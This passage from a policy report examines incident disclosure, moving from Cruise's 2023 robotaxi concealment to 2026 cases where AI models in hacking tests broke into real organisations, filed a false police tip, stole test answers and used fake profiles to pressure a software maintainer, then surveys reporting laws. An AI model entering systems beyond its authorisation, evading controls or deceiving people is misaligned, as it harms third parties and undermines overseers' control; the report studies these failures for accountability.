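- In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. It had written an update that would have kept the taxi still, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023).
- In December 2023, Cruise announced that it would cut 24% of its staff. By late January, eleven people involved in briefing regulators had left.
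- In January 2024, Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's case over its incomplete account. Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million.
- In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.
- In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record.

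The criminal fine was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps its promises. Cruise must cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year for three years. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California based the charge on Cruise's false written report (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). As with Uber's hidden data breach, the crime was deceiving a federal agency, not failing to inform the person harmed.

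The two federal fines totalled $2 million. Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise much more, but Cruise might have lost it even if it had been candid, because the DMV also cited the way the car had behaved.

### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under a Standing General Order. The order covers cars that drive themselves and cars that steer and brake while a human driver stays responsible. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

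NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving cars, they must also report within five days any crash after which a vehicle has to be towed away, and report less serious crashes with property damage monthly. Companies that fail to report fully or truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

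Under the previous version, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. It adds that most companies voluntarily contact NHTSA right after a noteworthy crash. That is weak reassurance, because Cruise emailed NHTSA at 7:25 the next morning and then gave a briefing that left out the dragging.

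More time might still improve the reports. With five days, the paralegal would have had a better chance of learning about the dragging, which more than 100 colleagues already knew about. Dropping the ten-day update is harder to defend. Companies must now update a report when they receive materially new information, but the dragging was not new to Cruise, which had left it out. Companies must also tell NHTSA about errors they discover, but someone has to reread the report to discover one. A fixed date for a second report at least prompts them to check, even though Cruise didn't correct the omission in its first follow-up report.

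The order is due to run until 2028. In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years. The federal government is also developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### Recall notices and the injured bystander

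Under the US federal regulation Part 577, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must normally write to its owners within 60 days, describing the defect, the risk and the free repair. In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million after admitting that it had failed to disclose a deadly defect to consumers and NHTSA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

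The letters go to owners because owners can bring the car in for repair. Cruise and GM owned all the robotaxis, so Cruise stated in its recall report that there was nobody to notify and that Part 577 did not apply. The woman under the car had no right to a letter, and a pedestrian hit by a privately owned car would not have one either.

The crash-reporting order does not help an injured pedestrian much. Companies send their reports to NHTSA, which publishes most of the information. But a company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the name of the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The pedestrian could therefore find her crash in the public data and still not learn what the software did, because a company would explain that in the narrative.

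Quinn Emanuel's report covers what Cruise told agencies, reporters, congressional staff and lobbyists, but has no section on what Cruise told the woman. She could have worked out what happened from the Forbes article, the recall report and Exponent's analysis, which Cruise published in January 2024 with parts blacked out. Cruise also said publicly that it was "profoundly remorseful" for her injuries, as ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports.

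NHTSA could close most of this gap by requiring companies to send the narrative to anyone the crash injured. This would take little effort, since a crash usually injures few people and the police generally know who they are. Companies would object that the narrative would help the injured person sue. Some might then write vaguer narratives, which would also give NHTSA less information.

### Deception or poor leadership

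Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day and showed it to city officials, who could easily have told the DMV. Some of the people who briefed officials, including the chief legal officer, said they had not known about the dragging when the briefings began.

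Other evidence is harder to explain away. Shortly after the DMV meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that her "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in" to the second movement. Luu's detailed notes on the report include this message and also record that the lawyer approved the written report that left the movement out. She may have been concerned because she wanted the regulators to know. But nobody at Cruise called them to make sure they did, and two interviewees had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed.

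Ten months after Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" a federal investigation. The charge is in tension with the firm's finding but does not quite contradict it. Cruise said the finding was about its oral briefings, while the charge concerned its written report. Companies also accept such agreements partly to avoid a trial, and prosecutors did not say in their announcement which employee had the intent.

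Intent to deceive may be the wrong test. Knowingly keeping the dragging from regulators would be concealment whatever the motive. By early afternoon, at least one senior lawyer at Cruise knew about the dragging and knew that regulators had probably missed it. The DMV was equally uninformed whether she and her colleagues hoped to fool regulators or assumed that somebody else would tell them. Chat messages and filings are timestamped, so a regulator can establish what a company knew and reported much more easily than what its employees intended.

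Judging companies by what they knew could punish them for honest confusion, such as a paralegal not knowing what the engineers had found, but the company is the one that can fix that confusion. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and a senior engineer or safety officer approve every crash report. Luu thinks the behaviour the law firm condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If so, many AI developers would need the same approval process.

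Concealment was also a bad risk for Cruise. At 6:56 that morning, an engineer warned colleagues that outsiders could discover the dragging by comparing Cruise's video with one already on social media. If the chance of discovery was 90%, concealment made sense only if being caught would do less than one-ninth more harm to Cruise than disclosure. Cruise's managers do not seem to have calculated this. They were trying to avoid another day of bad headlines, and a larger fine a year later might not have changed that. A question on NHTSA's form about whether the vehicle moved after the first impact might have done more, because the paralegal would have had to find out.

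## AI models that entered outside systems in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers took weeks or months to discover that their models had broken into the systems of unrelated organisations, whereas Cruise knew within hours that its taxi had dragged a woman. The break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, in which a developer or contractor tells a model to attack a simulated network. The models got onto the internet and attacked real systems.

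An organisation whose systems a model has entered is in much the same position as the patient with the missed tumour. The developer has records of what the model did, but the organisation may not have noticed anything.

| Developer and affected party | When it happened | Discovery | Notice to the affected party | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face that week; OpenAI on July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
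| OpenAI: four accounts on other services | July | By July 28 | Under way on July 28 | July 28 |
| OpenAI: a real website, in a contractor's test | Unclear | OpenAI heard on July 29 | By August 4 | August 4 |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Earliest in April | July 24 | Sent July 27; one not yet reached on July 30 | July 30 |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
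| OpenAI and Anthropic: outsiders affected by a UK government test | From July 25 | July 28 by the testers | Unclear | August 4 |
| Meta: one organisation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August 5 |
| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September 18 |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | July 18 | Unclear | October 7 | October 9 |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic wrote to three organisations three days after finding its cases, with a weekend in between. Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before anyone at the company knew about them, so a law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have changed little.

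Closer monitoring would have helped more. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, detected unusual data transfers three days after its test began and contained the activity within about an hour. But AISI didn't tell OpenAI for another six days.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, gave the first public notice on July 16, when it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. It did not know whose model the agent used. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens, although the company did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The company also reported the break-in to law enforcement and promised to contact affected parties directly.

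OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking on July 17 whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm went off in OpenAI's research systems, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files its models had stored on an outside service. According to OpenAI's technical report, when OpenAI warned Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. By talking, the companies connected the evidence each of them held. The next day, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

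The timing may have helped, because when OpenAI's staff made contact on July 20, they were warning a supplier about leaked credentials, which is routine and has almost no downside for the sender. A company that already suspected it was to blame might have consulted its lawyers first.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. An internal team noticed some of its models' disallowed internet access in late May, and security alarms went off on June 27 and July 5. After the second alarm, responders found that models had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the next day and resumed its tests the day after, before its incident responders understood how the models had been communicating with one another. As at Cruise, some employees had information that had not reached the people responsible for acting on it.

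The July 5 finding would probably not have required OpenAI to notify affected parties, because at the time it had evidence of damage only to its own systems. The finding was closer to a near miss. The break-in at Hugging Face began six days later.

OpenAI's models also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said on July 28 that it would keep notifying the services' owners. But the account holders are separate affected parties, and they would still need the services to pass the message on, just as patients need their hospital to tell them when a cloud company loses their records.

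### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23 and by the next day had found three cases among 141,006 test runs. On July 27 it sent notices to three organisations and to Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published the cases on July 30.

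Irregular also tested models for other developers. Two days after hearing from Anthropic, it told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI said on August 4 that the affected third parties knew, but did not say whether it or Irregular had told them. In this case and in one of Anthropic's, the test's fictional target shared its name with a real web address. The two developers' models may therefore have attacked the same company, though neither developer has named the company its model attacked.

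Anthropic's disclosure to organisations that had noticed nothing is weak evidence of what a developer would do about a failure that no contractor, competitor or journalist was likely to uncover. Developers benefit from concealing a failure when the chance of discovery is low, and by late July it was no longer low. Irregular had to know about the failure in order to fix its tests, and journalists were already investigating OpenAI. Disclosure would probably also do Anthropic less harm than before, because a competitor had just admitted to an arguably more serious failure. Anthropic may also simply have thought disclosure was right.

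Meta and Google disclosed less. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation during one of Irregular's tests. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. On August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta when it had notified the organisation, whether it had told any federal agency, and what its standard process was for notifying and helping affected organisations. She asked for answers by September 7.

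Google's three cases happened in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Google confirmed them on Friday, September 18, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026). TechSpot accuses Google of keeping quiet for months in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). That criticism depends partly on when Google found out. If Irregular told Google at about the same time as it told OpenAI, Google was publicly silent for about seven weeks. Google may also have promptly told the three companies in private.

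A company can disclose a failure publicly without the people affected learning that it concerns them. When Anthropic published its cases, a spokesperson declined to identify the companies involved (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The companies could learn what had happened from Anthropic's private messages, but their customers could read the public post without knowing that their own records were involved.

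### What Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic's July search relied on an AI agent to look through the records and covered only test runs that the company thought could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation group, Anthropic staff found a set of runs that the search had left out. The set included a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

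Anthropic found the January case while preparing for an independent review, before METR had examined it. If Anthropic had not agreed to share its records with outsiders, the affected parties would have waited even longer. This supports the use of audits, and is also a reason for developers not to treat their first search as complete.

The first account of a failure can be incomplete too. In July, Anthropic reported that in its most serious case, a model had extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The affected company would need to know about the deletions immediately so it could restore the records from a backup and check whether anything was missing.

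Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cases. In July it mainly blamed badly configured tests and said the models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had tended to misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless. It said it should have been more cautious about what the models believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

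Waiting for the fuller account would have left the organisations uninformed for another six weeks. A company changing its passwords needs to know which systems the model entered, what it took and where the data went. It has little use for a theory of what the model believed. A sensible first notice would give those facts, mark what is still uncertain and promise a correction. EU law similarly lets companies report a data breach in stages.

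Anthropic also had to decide who counted as affected. In one test, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it collected from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Anthropic counted the security company as one of its three affected organisations and also notified the public software library where the model had published the software. Anthropic did not mention telling the owners of the other 14 systems in its July account. They were also affected, since the software had put them at risk, but they may have been hard to identify, and some of the systems were probably automated scanners built to run suspicious programs.

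In another test, a model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses before entering one company's system. Notifying the owners of all 9,000 would be excessive, because such scanning is constant on the internet and usually harmless. A reasonable rule would require notice only after a model has run code on a system, used someone's credentials, or read or changed private data.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

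In one failure that did not involve a break-in, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. The police learned of this on October 7, 81 days later.

On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported in October that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

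Both positions are understandable. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did no harm. But the police could not have known it came from a model, and a detective who took it seriously might have wasted days on it or suspected an innocent person. The department would also want to check whether it had received similar tips.

The usual objections to reporting harmless errors are weak here. A police department is unlikely to be alarmed by such letters or tire of reading them, and Anthropic had only one recipient to contact. The harm threshold for disclosure could therefore be much lower for failures that affect a public body than for those that affect thousands of private individuals.

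The AISI tests show why people may need to hear about failed attempts that affected them. According to a letter from members of Congress, a Claude model tried to insert harmful code into an open-source software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge of it. That person would want to know that the profiles were fake, even if none of the code got in.

### Representative Casar's questions

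On August 10, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and a group of colleagues wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI. In the letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) asked about notice to affected parties in three places:

- When did the company first contact the organisations its models had entered?
- How many times in the past year had a model acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events had the company disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public?
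- What internal rules determine when the company must report such incidents to affected parties and others, and had it followed them?

Casar asked OpenAI almost the same questions. According to the companies' publications, the answer to the first question is July 27 for Anthropic's first three cases and July 20 for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

Anthropic replied on August 24. On September 2, Casar wrote back that the company had not addressed the question about the number of events and their disclosure, and had not fully answered the one about internal rules. OpenAI replied on August 31. Casar complained that it had not said how many events it had disclosed to anyone, had not named any government agency it had informed, and had not explained what happened to the credentials and data its models took. He asked both companies for full answers by September 15.

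Anthropic's later publications partly answer Casar. In September it reported that it had notified all the affected parties in its four cases, and in October it described the less serious actions on websites. The false tip in Philadelphia came three weeks before Casar first wrote, though Anthropic may not have known about it.

Companies have no legal duty to answer letters from individual members of Congress. Even a full answer would be hard to check, because most of the affected organisations are anonymous. They have good reasons to stay anonymous, since publicity could attract other hackers and lawsuits from their customers. In *Mata*, the judge made the lawyers file copies of their letters with the court. A developer could similarly send copies of its notices to a regulator, which could confirm that the notices were sent, without naming the recipients.

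### Who must tell the people in the database?

In a hypothetical case, a model finds a small car rental firm's customer database during a test. On April 20 it copies 300 unencrypted rows, each with a customer's name, address and driving licence number. The developer discovers the copy in its records on July 24 and tells the firm on July 27.

Under American state breach laws, the rental firm would normally have to write to the customers, even though it had no part in the test, because it owns the data and an outsider has acquired it. California gives the firm 30 days from when it learns of the breach, so customers there might not hear until August 26, more than four months after the model copied their details.

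Breach laws commonly refer to an unauthorised "person", but the firm would have a poor case for not sending the letters on the grounds that a model is not a person. Ordinary hackers use software too, and the rows ended up with a company, which the law does treat as a person. California's exception for data acquired in good faith would not apply either, because it covers only employees and agents of the business that holds the data, and the developer is neither.

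The firm has a better chance with the low-risk exemption that most states allow. If the developer promises that nobody read the rows and that it has deleted them, the firm might reasonably conclude that harm is unlikely. Its customers would then be relying on a promise from the company whose model took their data. Other copies may also exist. OpenAI found that one of its agents had copied a few rows from a private dataset on Hugging Face into a public one.

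In the EU, the rental firm would have 72 hours after hearing from the developer to report to its data protection authority, and would normally have to tell customers only if the risk to them was high. EU law also covers unauthorised access even when nothing is copied, which could matter in a case like Google's. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information from the companies it entered, so a law like California's, which requires someone to have acquired the data, might not apply.

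American breach laws probably don't require the developer to notify the customers. California's main notification duty falls on businesses that own or license the data. A lawyer could argue that the developer must tell the rental firm, as a cloud company would have to, because it holds the firm's data once its model has copied it. But that duty is meant for a custodian whose security has failed, and here the developer is the intruder. Legislators assumed that intruders would be criminals, so they had little reason to require intruders to notify anyone.

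EU law may also require disclosure. Article 14 of the GDPR requires an organisation that obtains someone's personal data from another source, and decides how and why to use it, to inform that person, normally within a month. If the GDPR covers the developer, and the developer keeps the rows in its research records, the customers could argue that this duty applies. The developer could reply that it never meant to collect the data, that it deleted the rows as soon as it found them, or that contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. The last argument would be hard to defend, since the developer's records contain 300 names and addresses.

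In a letter dated August 3, fifteen US state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They did not name a particular law or accuse OpenAI of failing to notify anyone. They asked it to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in and warned that failing to do so could bring sanctions if the matter went to court.

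Preserving records can conflict with protecting the people in them. Deleting the 300 rows would protect the rental firm's customers, but it might also destroy evidence and the only list of whose data the model took. The developer in the example could instead give the rental firm a copy, have a lawyer control access to its own copy, and delete that copy when the investigation ends.

The most serious gap is that breach laws probably don't require the developer to tell the rental firm about the breach, and AI-specific laws mostly direct reports to authorities. The firm must write to its customers once it knows, but they may never receive a letter if the developer keeps quiet or cannot get through to anyone, as Anthropic at first could not with one of the three organisations in its case.

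A legislator could require a developer whose model enters a system without permission to tell the system's owner and list the records the model took. If the owner did not respond within, say, ten days, the developer would have to pass the list to the attorney general, who could contact the owner's customers. It would be quicker for the developer to write to the customers directly, but it would have to keep using personal data it should never have had, and many customers would probably think a letter from an AI company they had never dealt with was a scam.

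## Laws and bills on AI incident reporting

No AI incident law in force would clearly require the developer to tell the car rental firm that a model had copied its customers' records. Legislators wrote these laws to inform governments about dangerous systems, and the bills before the US Congress have the same purpose. The laws differ in what triggers a report, how soon it is due and what officials may do with it. These differences affect whether an affected party could hear about a failure second-hand.

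### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of its obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or forms part of a medical device. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
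- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" extends the reporting duty to software that only advises people. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that an indirect causal link is enough, and gives a faulty medical analysis and a refused loan as examples. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting by pointing out that a doctor or bank employee made the final decision.

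Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or probably did. The latest date depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states;
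- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for anything else.

These periods run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that is slow to tell the provider can use up the provider's time to report. The Act requires deployers to inform the provider "immediately", which the Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If an electricity company takes 24 hours to tell the provider about an irreversible failure in its control software, the provider may have only one day left to report it.

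The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. That rule would have helped in the sepsis case, where the hospital needed access to the version of the software it was using that day.

Suppose a bank's software has been refusing loans to women because maternity leave left gaps in their employment. The bank tells the developer, which tells the national authority. The authority must then inform the European Commission and the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not require any of these organisations to tell the women. Under Article 86, the women could ask the bank to explain its decisions, but they would first have to suspect a problem.

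The AI Act does even less for the patient with the missed tumour. If the software is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The provider instead reports injuries under the EU's medical device rules, and those reports also go to an authority.

EU product safety law lets an authority order a company to alert the public or the product's end users to a risk. The authority does not have to use that power, though, and the end user of scan-reading software is arguably the hospital, not the patient.

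The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) lists public trust among the aims of reporting. Confidential reports seem unlikely to build trust among people who never learn about them.

### The largest models, and the new dates

A separate duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. Under Article 55, their providers must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's reporting template sets deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. This disclosure protection is modest, since it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

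In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Some companies that build both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it must now send Article 73 reports to the AI Office, which then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If software from a provider represented in Ireland harms a woman in Portugal, the AI Office informs the Irish authority. The amended Act does not expressly require it to pass the report to the Portuguese authority, although the woman would more naturally complain in Portugal.

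The amendments also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026 because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But those rules include the definition of a high-risk system and the deployer's duty to inform the provider. Until December 2027, a provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. The duty for the largest models has applied since August 2025 and is not affected by the postponement.

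If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules begin, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with exceptionally large amounts of computing power. It defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

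1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
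4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The developer has 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report only has to say when the incident happened, why it qualifies, briefly what happened and whether the model was in internal use. Reports are exempt from public records requests, though the state will publish anonymised annual summaries. Large developers that fail to report face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

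None of this requires the developer to contact an affected party. If a model causes an injury after its developer loses control of it, the emergency office will know within 15 days, but the injured person may find only an anonymised line in next year's summary. Members of the public can send the office their own reports, but people who don't know that AI was involved won't know to do so.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both use this definition of a critical safety incident, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator when the law takes effect in January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

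The shared definition is narrower than New York's original one. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models acting without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls. These events counted if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

### Colorado's notices

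Colorado's 2024 AI act dealt with discrimination and came closer to informing individuals than measures aimed at catastrophe. A developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and every deployer it knew of. A deployer that discovered discrimination would have had the same time to tell the attorney general. Someone who was refused a job or a loan would have received the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, usually, an appeal to a human.

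The person would thus have received notice of the decision, while the attorney general would have been told that the system was faulty. For example, a woman whose refusal letter cited "gaps in employment" would not have learned that the bank had already found the software biased against mothers.

Colorado's act never took effect in that form. Legislators delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to apply from January 2027. The new law keeps notices to people who receive an adverse decision, but drops the reports of discrimination and the developers' duty to warn other deployers about a known fault.

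### Did anyone have to report the July intrusions?

Arnold and Llerena tested the shared state definition against the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. Three of the four categories involve death, injury or enormous damage, and nobody was hurt. That leaves deception, which has three parts:

- **The models deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls.** They got around restrictions and stole the answers to a test, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. They might simply have used every available means of finishing the task.
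- **The deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** This was probably true. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, but it had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **The incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to establish, because a theft of test answers is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. A developer that is unsure whether the definition applies can also decide that it doesn't, and no official would know the question had come up.

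EU law may have come closer to requiring a report, since the 5-day reporting deadline for the largest models is meant for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the event must qualify as a serious incident, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in seriously harmed property. It is also debatable whether the duty covers an unreleased model used in a test.

Other American rules leave a similar gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and that breach laws cover exposed personal data. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if no consumer was harmed and neither these rules nor a sector-specific reporting rule applies.

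A clearer duty to report would not necessarily have helped Hugging Face. If the break-in had qualified for reporting in California, OpenAI would have had until August 4, 15 days after it made the connection, to tell the emergency office. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 without any such law. A legal duty would most benefit organisations broken into by an AI system whose developer prefers to stay quiet, but a report to the emergency office does not reach those organisations.

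### Three proposals in Congress

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026. PYMNTS reports that he described it as an early-warning mechanism. The bill would require developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky to report certain events to the department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one had occurred. These events include a model evading oversight, deceiving its operators or seeking unauthorised access to systems, even if no one is hurt.

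This trigger would probably have led to a report before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that models had internet access they weren't allowed to have. If that counted as getting around safeguards, and Commerce had designated the models, the report would have been due in early June, about five weeks before the break-in. OpenAI might have relied on the bill's exemption for behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it and doesn't indicate how the model would act once deployed, but the second condition would have been hard to show.

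The bill even covers some near misses. A developer would have to report a serious danger that only luck or an outsider averted, but not one that its own safeguards stopped. This distinction is sensible because the first kind is better evidence of what could go wrong next time, but it again leaves the developer to judge whether its safeguards stopped the danger.

In return, developers would get unusually strong protection for what they disclose. Nobody could use a report against the developer in court, and no government could use its contents to regulate the developer or penalise it for the incident, though officials could still act on the report to prevent a danger. The car rental firm could sue using its own server records, but it could not obtain the report or any document the developer had created solely to prepare it. The firm would therefore keep its legal rights but could use them only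 if it learned of the incident some other way. A developer that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives a month later. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if people were in imminent danger.

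The bill's definition follows California's but does not require injury for stolen weights or loss of control. The July break-in would fit much more easily under "loss of control", although the bill does not define the term. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue over violations. That may be an affected party's best hope under any of these proposals, because attorneys general also enforce breach laws and could ask whether the developer had told anyone.

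The third proposal, which has the fewest public details, is a bipartisan transparency bill that Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford announced on September 24, 2026. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. None of the three proposals is law.

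The table compares the duties to report incidents. The last column gives the closest thing each one offers to an affected party.

| Duty | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Protection | Penalty | Must anyone tell the affected party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | National authority or AI Office | Serious incident probably caused by the system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Can start incomplete; investigation follows | Confidentiality for business secrets | Fines | No, but an authority can order a warning |
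| EU, largest models | AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the template | Incident and possible remedies | Not an admission of wrongdoing | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Date, reason, short description | Exempt from records requests | Up to $1 million per violation | No, but the state publishes anonymised summaries |
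| New York, from 2027 | Office in the financial regulator | As in California | 72 hours | Similar to California's | Confidentiality | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Commerce Department | Listed behaviour, capabilities and some near misses | 7 days | Detailed description, causes, dangers | No use in court or regulation | Up to $2 million a day | No, but officials may use reports to reduce a danger |
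| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department; law enforcement | Critical safety incident, with or without injury for loss of control | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Date, reason, whether use was internal | Access limited to officials who need it | Up to $1 million a day | No, but state attorneys general can get the reports |

### Twenty other jurisdictions

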